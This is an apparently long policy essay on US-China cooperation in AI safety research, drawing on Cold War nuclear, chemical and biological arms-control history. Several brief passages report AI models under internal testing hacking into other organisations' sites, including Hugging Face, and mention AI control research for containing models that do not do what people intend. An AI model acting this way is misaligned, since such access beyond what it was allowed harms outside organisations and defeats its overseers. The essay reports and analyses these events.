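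A partner could also sabotage the verification method by leaving a flaw that later lets its government cheat while appearing to comply. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such methods in public and paying outsiders to find faults. That would help, though a government that found a useful flaw might well keep it secret rather than claim the reward.

Like other supporters of joint testing, Bucknall and colleagues expect it to build trust in the result. They cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists tested ways of measuring nuclear explosions. Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice named AI verification as a possible subject for joint work. But in 2025 Bucknall and colleagues described methods for verifying the use of computing hardware as "nascent" and wanted them backed by other measures, such as spot checks on chip shipments.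 They also considered language models beyond the reach of adequate mathematical proofs that an AI system meets its specification.

### Agreeing on what counts as an incident

Protocols are written procedures and standards. The United States and China could immediately use one that defines an AI incident, because their new communication channel has no public threshold for sending an alert. Experts would have to decide which events count, how serious they must be, whom to tell and what to disclose.

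Such a protocol does well on all four risks. Writing down a definition doesn't make any model more capable or give either side access to the other's systems. A message could report that a drone had ignored its operator for eleven minutes without describing the drone's software. A more likely problem is that states would shape the protocol to suit themselves. Bucknall and colleagues note that Chinese companies have promoted international telecommunications standards that favour them, though they regard such misuse as the exception. In an agreement on incidents, each military might insist on excluding its own secret systems, which would remove the cases that matter most for arms control.

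Protocols are low-risk partly because they involve little new science. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish collaboration, where parties work together, from coordination, where they agree on a goal and pursue it separately. Two governments could coordinate on a definition after a few meetings of specialists, without a joint laboratory or paper. Reviews of existing research involve more scientists. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in an interim scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, published in May 2024. The report shows that scientists from rival countries can assess civilian AI together, but agreeing on the evidence didn't commit any government to a limit.

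### Shared computers and dangerous tests

The ratings for infrastructure depend heavily on what the partners share. A joint computing cluster would let safety researchers study models too large for their universities' machines, and could also be used to test verification methods. But someone could use the same machines to build something harmful, or tamper with the software. Sharing testing software such as Inspect, which a British government institute developed, carries much less risk because it reveals little about any country's networks.

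Sharing an evaluation can help a rival build weapons, even though a test only measures what a model can already do. To measure a model's full ability to break into a military network, for example, testers must find the instructions that bring out its best performance. Such instructions can be very simple. Language models did much better on many tasks when researchers told them to "think step by step", and some developers have since made the phrase part of their models' standing instructions. Anyone who shares a method like this is also sharing a way to make the model more effective. A team building a cyberweapon can also use the test score to check its progress, and the test questions may reveal what the country that wrote them knows about attacking networks.

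Rivals can more easily share tests of whether a model produces false or biased statements than the tests that would reveal most about military danger, which they have the most reason to withhold. This matters for the official talks, because Bessent expects the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models. They could safely compare ways to keep test questions out of a model's training data, where the questions would inflate its score, but comparing ways to bring out its hacking skills would be much riskier.

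Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, defended official AI talks in July 2026 as a way to see where China is going. She asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Her argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it does not reassure Beijing about American motives and gives it a reason to send delegates who know less.

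Even a successful exchange about civilian models might reveal little about weapons. A chatbot that passes every joint safety test could still be dangerous in an early-warning centre where an officer has four minutes to decide whether to believe it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 meeting in Washington where more than 60 specialists in AI and nuclear policy discussed this gap. They observed that AI developers often don't understand nuclear operations or crisis decisions well enough to anticipate how their systems would behave in those settings. One resulting policy option is a separate testing regime for AI in nuclear-related systems, which would cover deliberate attempts to fool the AI, the performance of people and AI working together, and systems cut off from outside networks.

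The objection is strongest against evaluations. Methods for counting chips or measuring their use should carry over better, because military and civilian AI can run on the same hardware. But these methods can't show what an army does with a finished model. Research on civilian models also has some relevance to armed forces, because private companies lead the development of AI, and a military system may start from a commercial model and inherit its faults.

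### The locks on nuclear weapons

An often-cited precedent for selective sharing is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on research by Jeffrey Ding, write that the United States shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Both countries stood to gain, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a war that neither government wanted. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

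American documents confirm part of this history. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government records, the United States wanted the locks to prevent "an ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one". In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, dated 6 June 1962, President John F. Kennedy decided to buy suitable devices for all nuclear weapons stationed with NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use them. The locks were thus originally meant to control weapons within the alliance. His order doesn't show what Americans told the Soviet Union or when. Some accounts date an American offer of the technology to 1971. Both dates may be right if officials explained the idea in the 1960s and offered more detailed help later.

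The locks also show that sharing a technology can become riskier as it develops. In the early 1990s China asked for information that would help it develop its own locks, and the Clinton administration refused. By then the locks had become far more sophisticated, with parts deep inside the weapon, and answering would have revealed too much about American weapon design. When the United States considered helping Pakistan, Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. If AI safety methods develop in the same way, rivals will find them easiest to share early, while they are still simple and separate from the systems they protect.

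But the locks, though a safety device, also helped remove an obstacle to spreading nuclear weapons more widely. Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had stopped sending the weapons to NATO allies because they worried about security, according to the National Security Archive. The halt lasted until plans to install the locks were under way.

AI safety research can have the same effect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people compare a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers use this method to make models safer, but it also improves the models' performance. Similarly, a technique that stops a drone from attacking the wrong vehicle gives an army a reason to buy more drones.

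This cancels the benefit only if deployment grows enough. Suppose a new technique cuts the chance of a serious accident per drone by 90%. If an army then fields three times as many drones and uses them in the same way, it can expect 70% fewer accidents (3 × 0.1 = 0.3 of the old number). Accidents would increase only if it fielded more than ten times as many drones. The calculation covers only accidents, however, and a rival may respond to the larger fleet by buying more drones of its own, even though each drone is safer.

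The locks are also weak evidence for joint research, because American engineers developed them at home and the United States could share the idea without a scientific partnership. The example does support sharing a finished safety method with an enemy when that enemy's accidents would hurt both countries.

### Publishing safety research for everyone

*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, applies similar reasoning to AI. The Washington think tank published it shortly before the September talks, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models under internal testing had hacked into other organisations' sites. The paper proposes that both governments declare alignment and control research a public good and commit to publishing the latest results. Alignment research tries to make models do what people intend, while control research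 looks for ways to contain a model that doesn't. The proposal covers only this research, and the think tank wants American laboratories to keep guarding their other technology against China.

The main argument is that keeping a better safety technique secret brings no lasting advantage and makes it more likely that somebody else will build a model nobody can control. The United States might gain even if China published nothing in return, because Chinese companies could build American methods into the open models that people around the world download. That would make those models safer for Americans too.

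This argument is persuasive for accidents that cross borders, but less so for weapons. Autonomous drones that reliably follow orders give an army an advantage, and published research can't be taken back. The four risks suggest treating alignment and control differently. Bucknall and colleagues use reinforcement learning from human feedback, an alignment method, as their example of safety research that also improves performance. They are less worried about joint tests of control systems, which monitor and restrain a model, because they think such tests avoid some of the risks of testing the model itself. Rivals might therefore do better to start with control.

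The Center for American Progress also wanted the September talks to open with an American technical briefing on how OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, the model repository. Helen Toner, who directs the Georgetown research centre CSET, supports the general idea. She argues that one of the best ways to influence China is to show honestly what Americans are observing and how they are responding. The briefing would have to leave out some details, since a full account of the break-in could help someone repeat it.

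China's state broadcaster had said the talks should separate "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". The Center for American Progress considers this the right place to start. The principle is close to the idea of choosing subjects by risk, but the two governments may disagree about which issues are security threats. Beijing could classify American chip controls as commercial competition, while Washington defends them as a matter of security. The September summit produced the communication channel that the think tank had asked for, but no promise to publish safety research.

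## Did contact between scientists help bring about nuclear arms control?

American and Soviet scientists met regularly from the late 1950s, and over the same decades their governments signed a series of nuclear treaties. Supporters of research exchange cite this precedent more than any other, but better relations between the governments could explain both the meetings and the treaties. Judging how much the scientists contributed requires examining what they and officials did in each episode, and what would probably have happened if the scientists had never met.

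### The silence over fission

Physicists first tried to restrain a nuclear arms race before anyone knew how to build a bomb. In February 1939, weeks after news of uranium fission reached New York, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard warned Frédéric Joliot in Paris that physicists might have to stop publishing on fission. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs what followed from letters, telegrams and interviews. Szilard's circle won over a laboratory in Washington, two leading British physicists and, despite his doubts, Niels Bohr. They approached Joliot's team through Victor Weisskopf, a close friend of one of its members.

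The French refused the proposal. They doubted that every laboratory would keep to such an unusual pact, and if others published first, they might lose the money for their work on nuclear power. Because of a mistaken news release, they also believed that the Americans had already announced the main result. The proposal reached Paris quickly because the scientists were friends, but the French still had no assurance that everyone else would comply.

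Their next paper, in April 1939, estimated that each fission releases three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5), which suggested that a chain reaction was possible. According to Weart, the paper prompted physicists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, to alert their governments, which then began to support research.

American physicists began withholding papers on fission in 1940, as German troops overran France. Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send him such papers, and his committee decided which ones to hold back. In the official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, Smyth stresses that the arrangement was voluntary. Enrico Fermi had already agreed, reluctantly, to keep quiet about a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and could therefore be used in a reactor. German physicists got the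 same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed, however, that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded, correctly, that the United States had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

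Flerov's letter probably made little difference. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Georgy Flerov*). A spy in London had already confirmed to Moscow in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). Soviet intelligence had also obtained a British committee's report that a bomb was feasible (review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, The New York Review of Books, 1995). Stalin renewed nuclear research in September 1942 but made it a high priority only after Hiroshima (Physics Today). With so much information from spies, he would probably have done the same if American journals had kept publishing as before.

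The episode shows that both openness and secrecy can speed up a race. Governments learned from the French paper what might be possible, and Flerov inferred from the missing American papers that somebody was working on it. Szilard never meant his pact to include German or Soviet laboratories, so if it had succeeded, it would have kept knowledge from rivals rather than brought them to an agreement.

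### Pugwash and the problem of a test ban

Soviet scientists could hardly meet foreigners during Stalin's last years. They regained some freedom to do so after he died in 1953, and in 1955 the Soviet and American governments both sent scientists to a UN conference on civilian nuclear energy. The reviewer of Holloway's book remembers a young Soviet physicist telling an American how glad he and his colleagues were to have "been told to be nice and friendly".

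In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash in response to a manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein. They came as individuals and kept meeting every year or so under the village's name. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) introduces historical studies showing that delegates' independence varied. Chinese and Czechoslovak officials chose delegates for their political reliability, gave them instructions and questioned them afterwards. In Britain, Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who ran the organisation, were outsiders whom the government distrusted.

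A nuclear test ban was one of the first subjects on which governments needed scientists' help. Scientists could detect explosions in the air from a distance, partly by collecting radioactive debris. Underground tests were harder to identify because they shake the ground much as earthquakes do, and thousands of small earthquakes happen every year.

Seismologists can tell an underground explosion from an earthquake in several ways. An explosion pushes the rock around it outwards in all directions, so the first movement at every recording station should be a push. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault, so some stations first record a push and others a pull. Seismologists can also rule out an explosion if the source is 30 kilometres down, because nobody can bury a bomb that deep.

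Another method is to compare two types of wave. P waves travel through the Earth's interior like sound and usually arrive first, while surface waves travel along the ground. An earthquake usually produces stronger surface waves than an explosion with equally strong P waves, because it moves a longer stretch of rock for a longer time.

All these signs become harder to detect and interpret as the explosion gets smaller. The first push may disappear in background noise, and the surface waves may be too weak to measure. A government could also muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. To rule out cheating, inspectors would have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor, and Soviet leaders regarded such visits as a cover for spying. Better seismology could therefore make a ban easier to agree on by reducing the number of visits needed.

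### From the Geneva experts to the treaty of 1963

In July and August 1958, experts from four Western and four Communist countries met in Geneva to find out whether a test ban could work. Governments appointed the delegations, unlike at the private Pugwash meetings, and the Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat. The experts agreed on a worldwide network of roughly 170 land stations, which they thought could detect explosions down to about five kilotons.

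The day after the experts finished, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to negotiate a test ban and suspend American tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing that autumn. Eisenhower already wanted talks, but the experts' report let him answer officials who said that nobody could verify a ban. In this case, the scientists probably hastened an official decision.

The agreement among the experts didn't last. New data from American underground tests suggested that small explosions would be harder to identify than the experts had thought. Soviet negotiators suspected that the data were a pretext and objected to reopening the question. Barth describes how the scientists split along national lines in later technical talks. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks.

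According to Street (2025), the secretary of British Pugwash, American and Soviet scientists developed a new proposal for "black boxes" at a Pugwash meeting in 1962. These sealed instruments would record tremors inside a country without foreign staff. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered President Kennedy three such stations on Soviet territory. This is unusually good evidence of influence, because a specific idea can be traced from a meeting of scientists to a leader's offer within about three months.

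Street says the meeting influenced the test ban treaty of August 1963, but the treaty does not provide for black boxes. The two governments couldn't agree on how many inspections a complete ban would need, so they banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. Each could check the other's compliance with this limited ban from outside the other's territory, as those who stress interests and verification would expect.

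Kennedy and Khrushchev also had their own strong reasons to sign a test ban. They had come close to nuclear war over Cuba the previous October, and voters in many countries feared radioactive fallout. They would probably have reached a similar partial ban even if Pugwash had never existed.

But scientists had helped create the fear of fallout. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Scientists then publicly challenged official claims that fallout posed little danger. Kraft and colleagues credit them with a key role in changing opinion, and describe Pugwash as an early forum for comparing data on radiation. Scientists gained much of this influence by arguing with their own governments in public, which they could have done without meeting scientists from the other side.

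### The argument against missile defences

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty is a better example of persuasion across borders. It restricted each country to two small defensive sites. This was an odd limit for a government to want, since defences destroy missiles rather than cities and so seem harmless.

American scientists had worked out why missile defenses might be dangerous. If one country builds them, its rival will add missiles to get through. A weak defense also makes a surprise attack more tempting, because it might stop the missiles that survived a first strike. For example, a defense that could not stop a full salvo of 1,000 missiles might still stop the 50 that were left.

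American physicists presented this argument to Soviet colleagues at Pugwash in 1964 and repeated it in a smaller Soviet-American study group that grew out of the conferences. They met resistance, and as late as June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the argument when the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put it to him in person. Kosygin's government signed the treaty five years later.

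Matthew Evangelista of Cornell University is the leading historian of these contacts, and his book *Unarmed Forces* emphasizes Pugwash's role in preparing the treaty. It complements Adler's account of how the argument won support in Washington by explaining how the argument reached Moscow.

Soviet leaders may also have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to scientists. In September 1967 McNamara announced that the United States would build a missile defence. The Soviet system around Moscow worked poorly, so a treaty would save the Soviet Union from an expensive contest it might lose. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) lists the cost of the arms race and the rough equality of the two arsenals among the other factors that favoured cooperation. Satellites also made the deal easier, because the large radars that a missile defence needs are hard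 to hide from them.

With those incentives, some limit on missiles was likely by the early 1970s. The scientists most plausibly influenced the form of the agreement. Soviet officials who feared American technology could have responded by building more defences, but the American argument gave them a reason to see a ban on both sides' defences as a gain. If the argument appeared in Soviet policy papers before McNamara's announcement in September 1967, that would be strong evidence for this view. If officials adopted the argument only afterwards, it may just have helped them justify a decision they had made for other reasons.

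### The Sakharov boycott

In January 1980 the Soviet government banished Andrei Sakharov to the closed city of Gorky, shortly after he condemned the invasion of Afghanistan. Sakharov had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became the country's best-known dissident. In response, the US National Academy of Sciences suspended its joint seminars with the Soviet Academy, at first for six months. Thousands of Western scientists joined private boycotts, though some individual exchanges continued.

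The boycott can't show how cutting contact affected arms control, because arms control broke down at the same time and largely for the same reason. Cochran (1987) recalls in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that President Jimmy Carter broke off negotiations on a complete test ban after the invasion. The boycott also didn't quickly help Sakharov, who remained in Gorky until Mikhail Gorbachev let him return in December 1986.

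The Academy suspended the ordinary seminars to punish Moscow, but it considered talks about nuclear weapons too important to give up. That same year, it set up a committee on international security and arms control, which began meeting Soviet scientists in 1981.

### American instruments in Kazakhstan

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in the summer of 1985 and announced that verification would not be an obstacle to a ban. President Ronald Reagan opposed a ban and refused to stop American tests. A private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), then tried to show that monitoring could work.

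Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the NRDC, proposed on 22 May 1986 that the NRDC and the Soviet Academy jointly run seismic stations near both countries' test sites. Velikhov, by then advising Gorbachev, got his government's approval within six days. The NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks, and the first station in Kazakhstan opened on 9 July. By the end of August the Americans and their Soviet colleagues had set up three stations there, each about 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site.

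The stations could help to settle a dispute over cheating. Under a treaty signed in 1974, the two countries had agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The Reagan administration said that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. Its estimates depended on a calculation that van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, set out. Seismologists first work out a magnitude from the P waves:

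*m* = log(*A*/*T*) + *C*

*A* is the height of the largest wave in the first few seconds, *T* is the duration of one cycle of that wave, and *C* corrects for distance. They then use a second equation to find the yield in kilotons, *q*:

*m* = *a* + *b* × log *q* + bias

The constants *a* and *b* come from past explosions of known size, many of them in Nevada. The formula needs the bias term because the hot rock beneath Nevada weakens P waves more than the cooler rock beneath Kazakhstan does, so the same bomb looks bigger if it goes off in Kazakhstan. American experts had known about the problem since the 1960s. For an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska in 1965, their Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

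Suppose, with invented values, that *a* is 4, *b* is 0.8 and the bias is 0.35. A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons then has a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who leaves out the bias would calculate a yield of about 410 kilotons and report a flagrant violation.

The new stations made it possible to measure the correction directly. The US government knew how powerful its own tests were, and a P wave weakens by the same amount whether it travels from Nevada to Kazakhstan or the other way. By recording American tests from Kazakhstan, scientists could therefore work out how to adjust the American measurements of Soviet tests.

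Cochran reported that the first results were consistent with Soviet compliance. Van der Vink and Paine later reached the same conclusion, finding that with the best correction, the few tests that seemed too large were within the normal scatter of the measurements. Cochran ran the project and Paine worked for the NRDC, so neither is a neutral source. But other seismologists had already been revising the correction, and the case against the Soviet Union was weakening before the stations produced much data. The project's political effect was probably greater than its scientific one, because it put American monitors beside a Soviet nuclear test site.

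When the Soviet authorities resumed testing in February 1987, however, they required the Americans to switch off the stations during each test. A military official flew in a few days beforehand to seal the instruments. Delays in restarting the stations kept them out of action about half the time in the first weeks.

The American government was more obstructive. It wouldn't let the Soviet seismologists visit their planned stations in Nevada unless they first watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of the measuring method that Reagan preferred. If they declined, they could stay in the country for only seven days. Cochran complained that American scientists had more freedom to travel and work in the Soviet Union than Soviet scientists had in the United States.

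Evangelista counts Soviet acceptance of intrusive inspections among the successes or partial successes of the scientists and activists who worked across borders. The timing partly supports him, because the missile treaty of December 1987 provided for such inspections. But Gorbachev had said he was open to verification before Cochran made his proposal, and in September 1986 his government accepted inspections of military exercises in separate talks in Stockholm. He would probably have moved towards accepting inspections even without the NRDC. The project let him try out foreign monitors at little risk and show sceptics at home and abroad that such monitoring could work.

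Contact between scientists didn't bring about a test ban. Cochran believed that verification had been the main obstacle until Reagan took office. Van der Vink and Paine blame several American administrations for being unwilling to stop developing new weapons. On either account, better seismology could not change the policy of a president who wanted to continue testing.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

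Reagan preferred a measuring method called CORRTEX. Engineers run a cable down a hole close to the bomb, and the spreading shock wave crushes the cable. They estimate the explosion's power from how fast the cable shortens. Soviet experts objected that the method was unreliable if the other side cheated. Cochran agreed, writing that the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or more if the inspectors didn't know the local rock and the layout of the site.

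The two governments decided to test the methods together in the Joint Verification Experiment. In the late summer of 1988, American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear explosion in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. Many of the scientists came from the laboratories that designed the weapons. The two countries had also exchanged data on past tests that June, twelve years later than planned under the 1974 treaty.

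The results helped negotiators write detailed verification rules for the 1974 treaty and a companion treaty on peaceful explosions. The US Senate approved both in September 1990. Joint scientific work thus contributed directly to arms control, more clearly than in any earlier episode. However, it followed a political decision to cooperate. The scientists were carrying out an official agreement, and they could not have had access to each other's bombs without one.

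The limit they made verifiable was also high. In 1974 the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons. President Richard Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but his defence secretary insisted on at least 150, a limit that hardly affected the American weapons programme. The treaty didn't take effect until 1976, so both countries had almost two years to test larger bombs first. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations insisted on ratifying the old treaties first so they could put off a complete ban.

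The United States carried out about 220 underground nuclear tests between 1976 and 1990, and the Soviet Union about 278. Pressures other than contact between scientists did more to end the testing. In 1989 two Soviet tests accidentally released radioactive material, setting off a popular movement in Kazakhstan that helped to shut the test site there. In 1992 the US Congress imposed a moratorium on testing against the wishes of President George H. W. Bush.

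### What the historians dispute

Historians agree that the meetings took place and that some participants had influential friends, but they disagree about how much changed as a result. Evangelista found a Soviet report from September 1972 in the papers of the scientist Mikhail Millionshchikov. In it, Millionshchikov reviews fifteen years of Pugwash and traces six agreements, including the 1963 test ban, the ABM Treaty and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, to Pugwash proposals.

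The document is valuable because it was written for Soviet readers rather than Western admirers. But Millionshchikov led the Soviet Pugwash group and was reporting to the Academy that supported it, so he had reason to be generous about its influence. A list of proposals that later appeared in treaties doesn't show that negotiators got them from Pugwash.

Kraft and colleagues are more cautious, although they praise Evangelista's book and build on it. They note that many government records remain secret and that informal conversations leave few traces. They conclude that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion and may also have influenced policy directly. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in *Dialogue Across Divides*, write that Pugwash "helped lay the groundwork" for several treaties, a phrase that doesn't specify how much influence it had.

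The studies that Kraft and colleagues introduce show that Communist governments tightly controlled their Pugwash delegates. This seems to weaken the case for Pugwash, since a Czechoslovak physicist with official instructions could not simply follow the evidence. But a delegate whom officials questioned after each meeting was also a reliable way to get a message to them. Russell and Rotblat were free to say what they liked but had much less access to their own government. The scientists who seem to have mattered most, such as Velikhov, had their leaders' trust and enough standing to present unwelcome arguments to them.

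Western governments also used the contacts. Kraft and colleagues cite the historian John Krige's claim that intelligence gathering played a part in the 1950s exchanges on civilian nuclear energy. Some critics described Western campaigners for arms control as unwitting tools of Soviet policy. The Soviet Union certainly tried to influence debates about arms control, but it remains unclear how much it achieved.

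Three decades of contact between scientists did not prevent the world's nuclear arsenals from growing more than tenfold, from roughly 6,000 weapons when Pugwash first met to about 70,000 at the peak in 1986. This growth is the best reason to doubt that the scientists had a large effect, although it might have been even greater without the meetings. There is better evidence that they helped with particular tasks, such as making a limit verifiable or explaining an unfamiliar danger, once leaders had their own reasons to listen.

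### Why these contacts were unusual

Very little of this history involves scientists writing ordinary research papers together. Rotblat said that Pugwash was "never intended to be a purely academic exercise", and that most participants advised policymakers or could reach them. Around 1960 an arms control seminar at Harvard and MIT brought together Paul Doty and Jerome Wiesner, both prominent in Pugwash, with Henry Kissinger and McGeorge Bundy. Within about a year Wiesner was Kennedy's science adviser and Bundy his national security adviser. Kissinger was national security adviser when Nixon signed the ABM Treaty.

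The NRDC project came closest to joint research, because Americans and Soviets ran instruments together and shared data. But they were studying how to monitor a weapons agreement, and Velikhov could take the results to Gorbachev.

The Sakharov boycott also suggests that arms control didn't need much routine scientific exchange. The American and Soviet academies cut back routine cooperation for much of the period before the 1987 missile treaty, but a few scientists kept talking about weapons. Some of those scientists had met through earlier exchanges, so ordinary research may still have helped bring them together.

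Evangelista doubts that the Soviet experience can be applied directly to China. Americans and Soviets had little contact outside government, so the few scientists who did were valuable to officials. American and Chinese researchers have far more contact, so he thinks meetings between their arms control specialists are less "special". He also leaves open whether Chinese scientists have the privileged access to their leaders that Soviet scientists had, and whether those leaders could follow the scientists' advice if the security establishment objected.

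## What scientific contact did and failed to do for chemical and biological weapons

Chemistry and biology are closer to AI than nuclear weapons, which were a government technology from the start, because companies and universities do most of the work and much of it is dual-use. Chemists also had routine international ties before the First World War. The record of the two fields is therefore a good test of whether ordinary research contact makes rivals safer.

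### Chemists before and after Ypres

In April 1911 the main chemical societies of France, Britain and Germany founded the International Association of Chemical Societies. By 1914 it had fourteen member societies, and a German, a British and a French president had served in turn (Fauque, 2020, *The Foundation of IUPAC (1919)*). The members worked on atomic weights and on common names and formulas for compounds, so that a chemist in Berlin could easily read a paper from Paris. The Belgian industrialist Ernest Solvay offered to fund the association for thirty years.

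The war ended these plans. In 1914 the association's first president, Wilhelm Ostwald, joined 92 other German scientists and intellectuals in signing a manifesto that backed the German army and denied its crimes in Belgium. Van Tiggelen and Fauque (2012) list Fritz Haber, Walther Nernst and Emil Fischer among the other signatories. All three served on the army's committee on chemical weapons, where Haber proposed using chlorine.

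On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops released 150 tonnes of chlorine from 5,730 cylinders along about six kilometres of the front. Friedrich and James (2017) write in *From Berlin-Dahlem to the Fronts of World War I* that the gas reportedly killed about 1,000 people and injured 5,000. The gas troops included James Franck, Otto Hahn and Gustav Hertz, all future Nobel laureates. Britain and France soon expanded their own gas research.

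Professional friendship didn't stop scientists from making weapons to use against their colleagues' countries. But the association had never tried to limit weapons, so its failure is weak evidence about contact intended to limit them.

After the war, Allied chemists excluded Germany from the association's successor, partly because of the gas attacks. Governments, including Germany's, signed the Geneva Protocol in June 1925 while the exclusion was still in force. The protocol bans the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but it doesn't ban their production or provide for inspections.

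In the United States, chemists then worked against the agreement. At least 500 members of the American Chemical Society had served in the army's Chemical Warfare Service, which was fighting to survive in peacetime. More than a thousand members met in Los Angeles and passed resolutions calling the ban a danger to humanity and to American security. They argued that gas was more humane than explosives. The society also lobbied every senator. According to NTI, lobbying by the Chemical Warfare Service and the chemical industry kept the protocol from a vote in 1926.

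President Calvin Coolidge's government made the chemists' task easier by letting almost eighteen months pass between the signing and the Senate debate, and by not enlisting the army and navy leaders who favoured the treaty. In 1922 the Senate had approved an earlier ban on chemical weapons by 72 votes to none, after only seven weeks. So the chemists were probably not the only reason for the defeat. They showed that experts can use their access to officials to oppose a limit as well as support one. The society reversed its position in 1970, and the United States ratified the protocol in 1975.

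Germany and the Soviet Union cooperated on chemical research in these years to make weapons. The Treaty of Versailles had forbidden Germany to produce poison gas. War on the Rocks' *Sowing the Wind* describes secret bases in the Soviet Union where officers of the two countries trained together and teams of scientists and engineers developed weapons. Two of the bases were for chemical weapons. The better known, Tomka, operated near the Volga from 1928 to 1933. German commanders gained a place to rearm in secret, and the Soviet Union received money, expertise and new military technology, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Historian offers first deep dive into secret German Soviet alliance*.

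Germany and the Soviet Union went to war eight years after the closure of Tomka, their joint chemical weapons testing site. Neither used gas against the other on a large scale, but fear of retaliation explains that better than their earlier partnership does. Tomka shows why joint research should not be treated as a sign of peaceful intentions without considering what the research is for.

### A biological treaty without inspections

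President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons worldwide. The British draft would have banned research on them and allowed inspections. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) says American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

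A few months earlier, at the end of 1971, Soviet leaders had approved a huge expansion of their own programme. It came to include 40 to 50 research and production sites, several of which could have begun producing thousands of tonnes within a year of an order.

Leading scientists were among the main supporters of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Leitenberg names a small group of senior members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences among those who kept it going, alongside the general staff and the officials in charge of the arms industry. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who became vice-president of the Academy in 1974 according to the encyclopedia entry *Ovchinnikov, Yury Anatolyevich*, reportedly persuaded the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that the new molecular genetics had military uses. Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme's nominally civilian branch, also lists the Academy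 among the participants in his memoir *Biohazard*. American scientists held seminars and discussed nuclear arms control with this same Academy.

In Haas's theory, experts need technical authority and the attention of a leader who is unsure what a new science can do in order to gain influence. Ovchinnikov had both and used them to start an arms programme. The theory does not explain which policy scientists will support.

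Scientific exchange doesn't seem to have helped the Soviet programme much. Leitenberg traces some of its knowledge to captured Japanese work, two books by the American researcher Theodor Rosebury, and technical details the Pentagon had carelessly published. Soviet scientists could get all of this without an American partner.

The US government also added to Soviet suspicions. Even after Nixon's announcement, and until 1971, the FBI and the army used a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret American programme was continuing. After interviewing former Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision. But the deception shows that a government can undermine the truthful accounts its scientists give to foreign colleagues.

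The West learned the extent of the Soviet biological weapons programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, who defected to Britain in October 1989 during a trip to France. American and British leaders and diplomats then raised the programme with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times in little more than a year, without success. Western experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and came away more suspicious, as Hoffman (2010) recounts in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*.

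Russia agreed in 1992 to open its military laboratories, but talks on how to do so collapsed in 1996. Joint civilian work achieved more. The United States and the European Union paid to convert the former agricultural and nominally civilian sites, and the accompanying visits assured them that the work there was now legitimate. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. Scientific cooperation therefore brought some transparency, but only where the Russian government was willing to let foreigners in.

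### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

At least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in April and May 1979. Anthrax mainly affects livestock, but people can catch it by handling infected animals, eating their meat or breathing in spores. The Soviet government told American diplomats in March 1980 that the victims had eaten bad meat. American officials suspected that spores had escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology site in the city. Such a leak might be evidence that the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention.

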